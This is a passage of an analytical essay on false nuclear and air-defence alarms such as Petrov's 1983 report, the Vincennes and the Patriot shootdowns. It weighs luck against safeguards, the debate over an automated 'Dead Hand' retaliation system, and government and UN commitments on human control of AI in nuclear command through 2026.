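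One safeguard is to check whether the same clues also appear in real attacks. The Iraqi aircraft that attacked the Stark first appeared to be on a routine flight, so apparently harmless behaviour does not prove that an aircraft is harmless. The Vincennes's altitude data were better evidence of a harmless aircraft, because a fighter diving at the ship would not have been climbing steadily.

### Luck and control

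Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that people mistake luck for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he warns that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck but scholars have not accounted for it. If people assume that safeguards produced every good outcome, they have little reason to improve those safeguards.

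Kahneman and Klein describe a similar danger for individuals. People who succeed by chance can come to believe they have a skill and become overconfident. An armed force could make the same mistake after a series of harmless false alarms.

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report that Pelopidas also co-wrote, concluded that individuals, often disobeying protocol, had prevented nuclear use on several occasions. That description fits these four cases poorly. The American officers used their procedures for checking a warning, and accounts differ on whether Petrov's orders required him to judge the alarm or only pass it on.

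Other scholars think writers have exaggerated the danger. Tertrais (2017) argues in *"On the Brink"—Really?* that no incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 despite many crises, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably more than 50 years ago.

The long period without nuclear use is evidence against a very high risk, but not against a smaller one. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding it for 80 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it would be about 45 per cent. The record is also biased, because after a nuclear war there might be few people left to study what went wrong.

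Calling every good outcome lucky explains little, so it is better to remove one fortunate fact and ask what would probably have happened without it. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedures, the General Staff would probably still have waited in 1983 even if another officer had been on duty and confirmed the attack. In June 1980, it was lucky that the chip produced implausible numbers, but officers' ability to check the sensor data was a deliberate safeguard.

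The second jet's crew survived the Gettysburg's mistakes because the missile passed just behind them, while the third jet escaped because someone on the ship stopped the engagement. A count of aircraft lost would treat both cases as successes.

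## How the cases are used in the debate over human control

Petrov's 1983 report has become the standard example in arguments for keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, opens his book *Army of None* (2018) with it. He argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed its programming without understanding the consequences. The satellite computer had given the false warning its highest reliability rating, so a system that acted on that rating would have treated the attack as real.

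However, programmers could have written some of Petrov's reasoning into the machine. A rule to reject any report of fewer than ten missiles would have stopped the 1983 alarm, and automatically comparing NORAD's display with the sensors would have exposed the false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980. Scharre's argument still holds because programmers can write rules only for faults they foresee. Oko's designers, for example, had not allowed for the reflections that probably caused the alarm. Petrov could draw on knowledge from outside the program, such as what real test launches looked like.

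A rule based on the enemy's assumed plans can also go out of date. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has said that the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage nuclear escalation in a conventional war, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If the other side expects small strikes, a report of five missiles is weaker evidence of a false alarm than Petrov thought.

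The Vincennes is a harder case for Scharre's argument, because the ship's computer had recorded the airliner correctly and the crew was wrong. One answer is to fire only if the machine and the person both identify an attack. Suppose each mistakes 10 per cent of false alarms for attacks, misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and errs independently of the other. Together they would fire on only 1 per cent of false alarms but would miss almost 10 per cent of real attacks. A nuclear power whose submarines can retaliate later may accept the extra misses, but the captain of a ship under missile attack may not. The protection against false alarms disappears if the person just agrees with the machine's label.

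### The proposal for automatic retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, drew the opposite lesson from short decision windows. In August 2019 they argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, on Air University's website, that "attack-time compression" was weakening deterrence because an enemy might strike if it thought American leaders would not have time to respond. They thought the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the system would detect an attack, choose the response and direct the nuclear forces, based on decisions that people had made in advance.

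The title refers to a Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official, so a person still made the decision. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have made that decision itself, using the kind of warning data that proved false in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

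By the earlier estimate based on Marsh's figures, a shared fault could make both types of sensor report a false attack about once a century, and a system that fired whenever they agreed would launch each time. A person who independently rejected nine in ten of these alarms would reduce mistaken launches to one in a thousand years. A system that learned from data might do better than fixed rules, but it would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to learn from.

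The War on the Rocks essay raises a different objection, that a government could use an automatic threat to coerce others as well as to defend itself. A rival that believed nobody could call off the response might give way in a dispute unrelated to a nuclear attack.

Most reactions to the article were critical. That October, Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the authors had chosen a provocative title to draw readers into the subject. About five years later, the two men repeated their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They pointed to China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's expansion, and wrote that nobody knew whether a president could make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate.

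Their question is fair, but a larger threat does not make the sensors more reliable. The Soviet arrangement also suggests a way to deal with the loss of a country's leaders without letting a computer decide, though it increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war.

### Supervisors who are able to disagree

John Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that putting a person in charge is not enough without the training and time to question the system.

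Some people now make the same argument about AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He wanted clear rules on which decisions must stay with humans. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The Patriot shootdowns partly fill that gap, although they involved older software.

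Hawley accepts that better training cannot give operators more time during a large salvo of missiles. But salvos were rare in 2003, and most of the aircraft near the Patriot batteries were friendly. Commanders could keep the batteries in semi-automatic mode until a salvo began, though crews might then react too slowly to the first missiles.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment, accountability and soldiers' skills as the US military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). The aim of protecting skills is close to Hawley's concern, since people who rarely do a job themselves find it hard to notice when a machine does it badly.

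### Giving people more time

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, argued for years that governments should take their missiles off launch-ready alert, so that firing them would take hours or days. Wright and Podvig also want to remove the pressure to launch quickly.

This remedy depends much less on good judgment. If nobody can launch for several hours, an officer who wrongly confirms an attack will see his mistake when no warheads arrive. Lowther and McGiffin started from the same problem, the short time for a decision, but they wanted to speed up the response.

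Critics of low readiness worry that in a crisis each government might hurry to make its missiles ready again, and that its rival might take these preparations for the start of an attack. The side that finished first might also be tempted to strike. Supporters can reply that finishing first gives little advantage if the other side has submarines at sea that would survive to retaliate. That argument is stronger for the United States than for a country that keeps most of its submarines in port. A government could instead remove launch on warning from its plans without changing the readiness of its missiles. This would give neither side a reason to race to restore readiness, but rivals could not verify the change.

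Perry World House's account of 2026 suggests that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. Perry World House still thinks agreements on AI in nuclear command may be easier to reach than other kinds of arms control.

The crew of a ship or missile battery cannot gain more time to decide in this way, because their time depends on how soon the incoming missile would hit. Commanders can make the decision easier by keeping harmless aircraft away, as Iran could have done in 2020 by closing Tehran's airport.

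### What governments have promised

A promise of human control can apply to the warning that sensors and software produce, the advice that officers give on it, or the final order to fire. The best-known promise covers only the order. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had not made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Under this wording, software could still classify the warning and draft the advice, as long as a person made the decision.

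In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US Defense Department promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers advice and probably the assessment of warnings. But a new administration can replace a posture review without congressional approval.

The law is narrower. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards would not stop a president from relying on a false warning.

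Britain and France have promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, the UN General Assembly took note of this policy and of the US-Chinese statement. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

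The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. The resolution is not legally binding.

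Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution even though it quoted their own policy, so a vote against it does not show that a government wants machines to decide. The United States objected to a separate resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It may have opposed the nuclear resolution for the same reason.

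| Commitment | Warning | Advice | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese leaders, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Probably, if critical to the decision | Yes | Yes |
| US law, 2024 | No | No | Yes, including checks that the order is genuine |
| British and French policy | Probably, if critical to the decision | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | If early warning counts as part of the command system | Yes | Yes |

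The difference matters because Petrov gave advice and the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 checked warnings. A government could automate both jobs and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made. In air defence, people appear to have chosen to fire in four of the five shootdowns, with the F/A-18 in 2003 the likely exception. A rule that covered only the final order would therefore have prevented few of these mistakes.

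Even a promise that covers warnings and advice may have little effect if "oversight" means only that someone is watching. The Patriot crews were watching their screens when they accepted the wrong labels.

### The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026 the White House announced that a new US-Chinese dialogue on AI would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments aimed to share methods for testing advanced models, keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not list nuclear command among these aims.

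President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency carried only a more general remark by Xi that AI should remain under human control.

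According to Frudd, Bessent said the leaders also discussed nuclear weapons but did not connect that subject with the AI dialogue. By late November, there was no public sign that the dialogue had taken up nuclear command.

Bessent's wording is broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to conventional forces too. It is also weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. It doesn't mention warnings or advice, and shooting at a single unidentified aircraft may not count as a major military action.

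Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the term for different levels of automation. His proposals and those of Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution appeared before the September summit, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems.

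The proposed limits on cyberattacks would help protect warnings, because an intruder in a command network could alter what officers see. A hotline could give officers information from outside their own sensors, although an attacker could use it to lie. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

### Rules for air defence

The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training in a system's limits, which is close to what Hawley recommended. But some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons, as long as an operator supervises them.

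Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October, American diplomats said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI (PressAfrik, *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets without a person would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode, but it would not cover the decisions to fire on Flight PS752 or on the jets in the Gettysburg case, because people made them.
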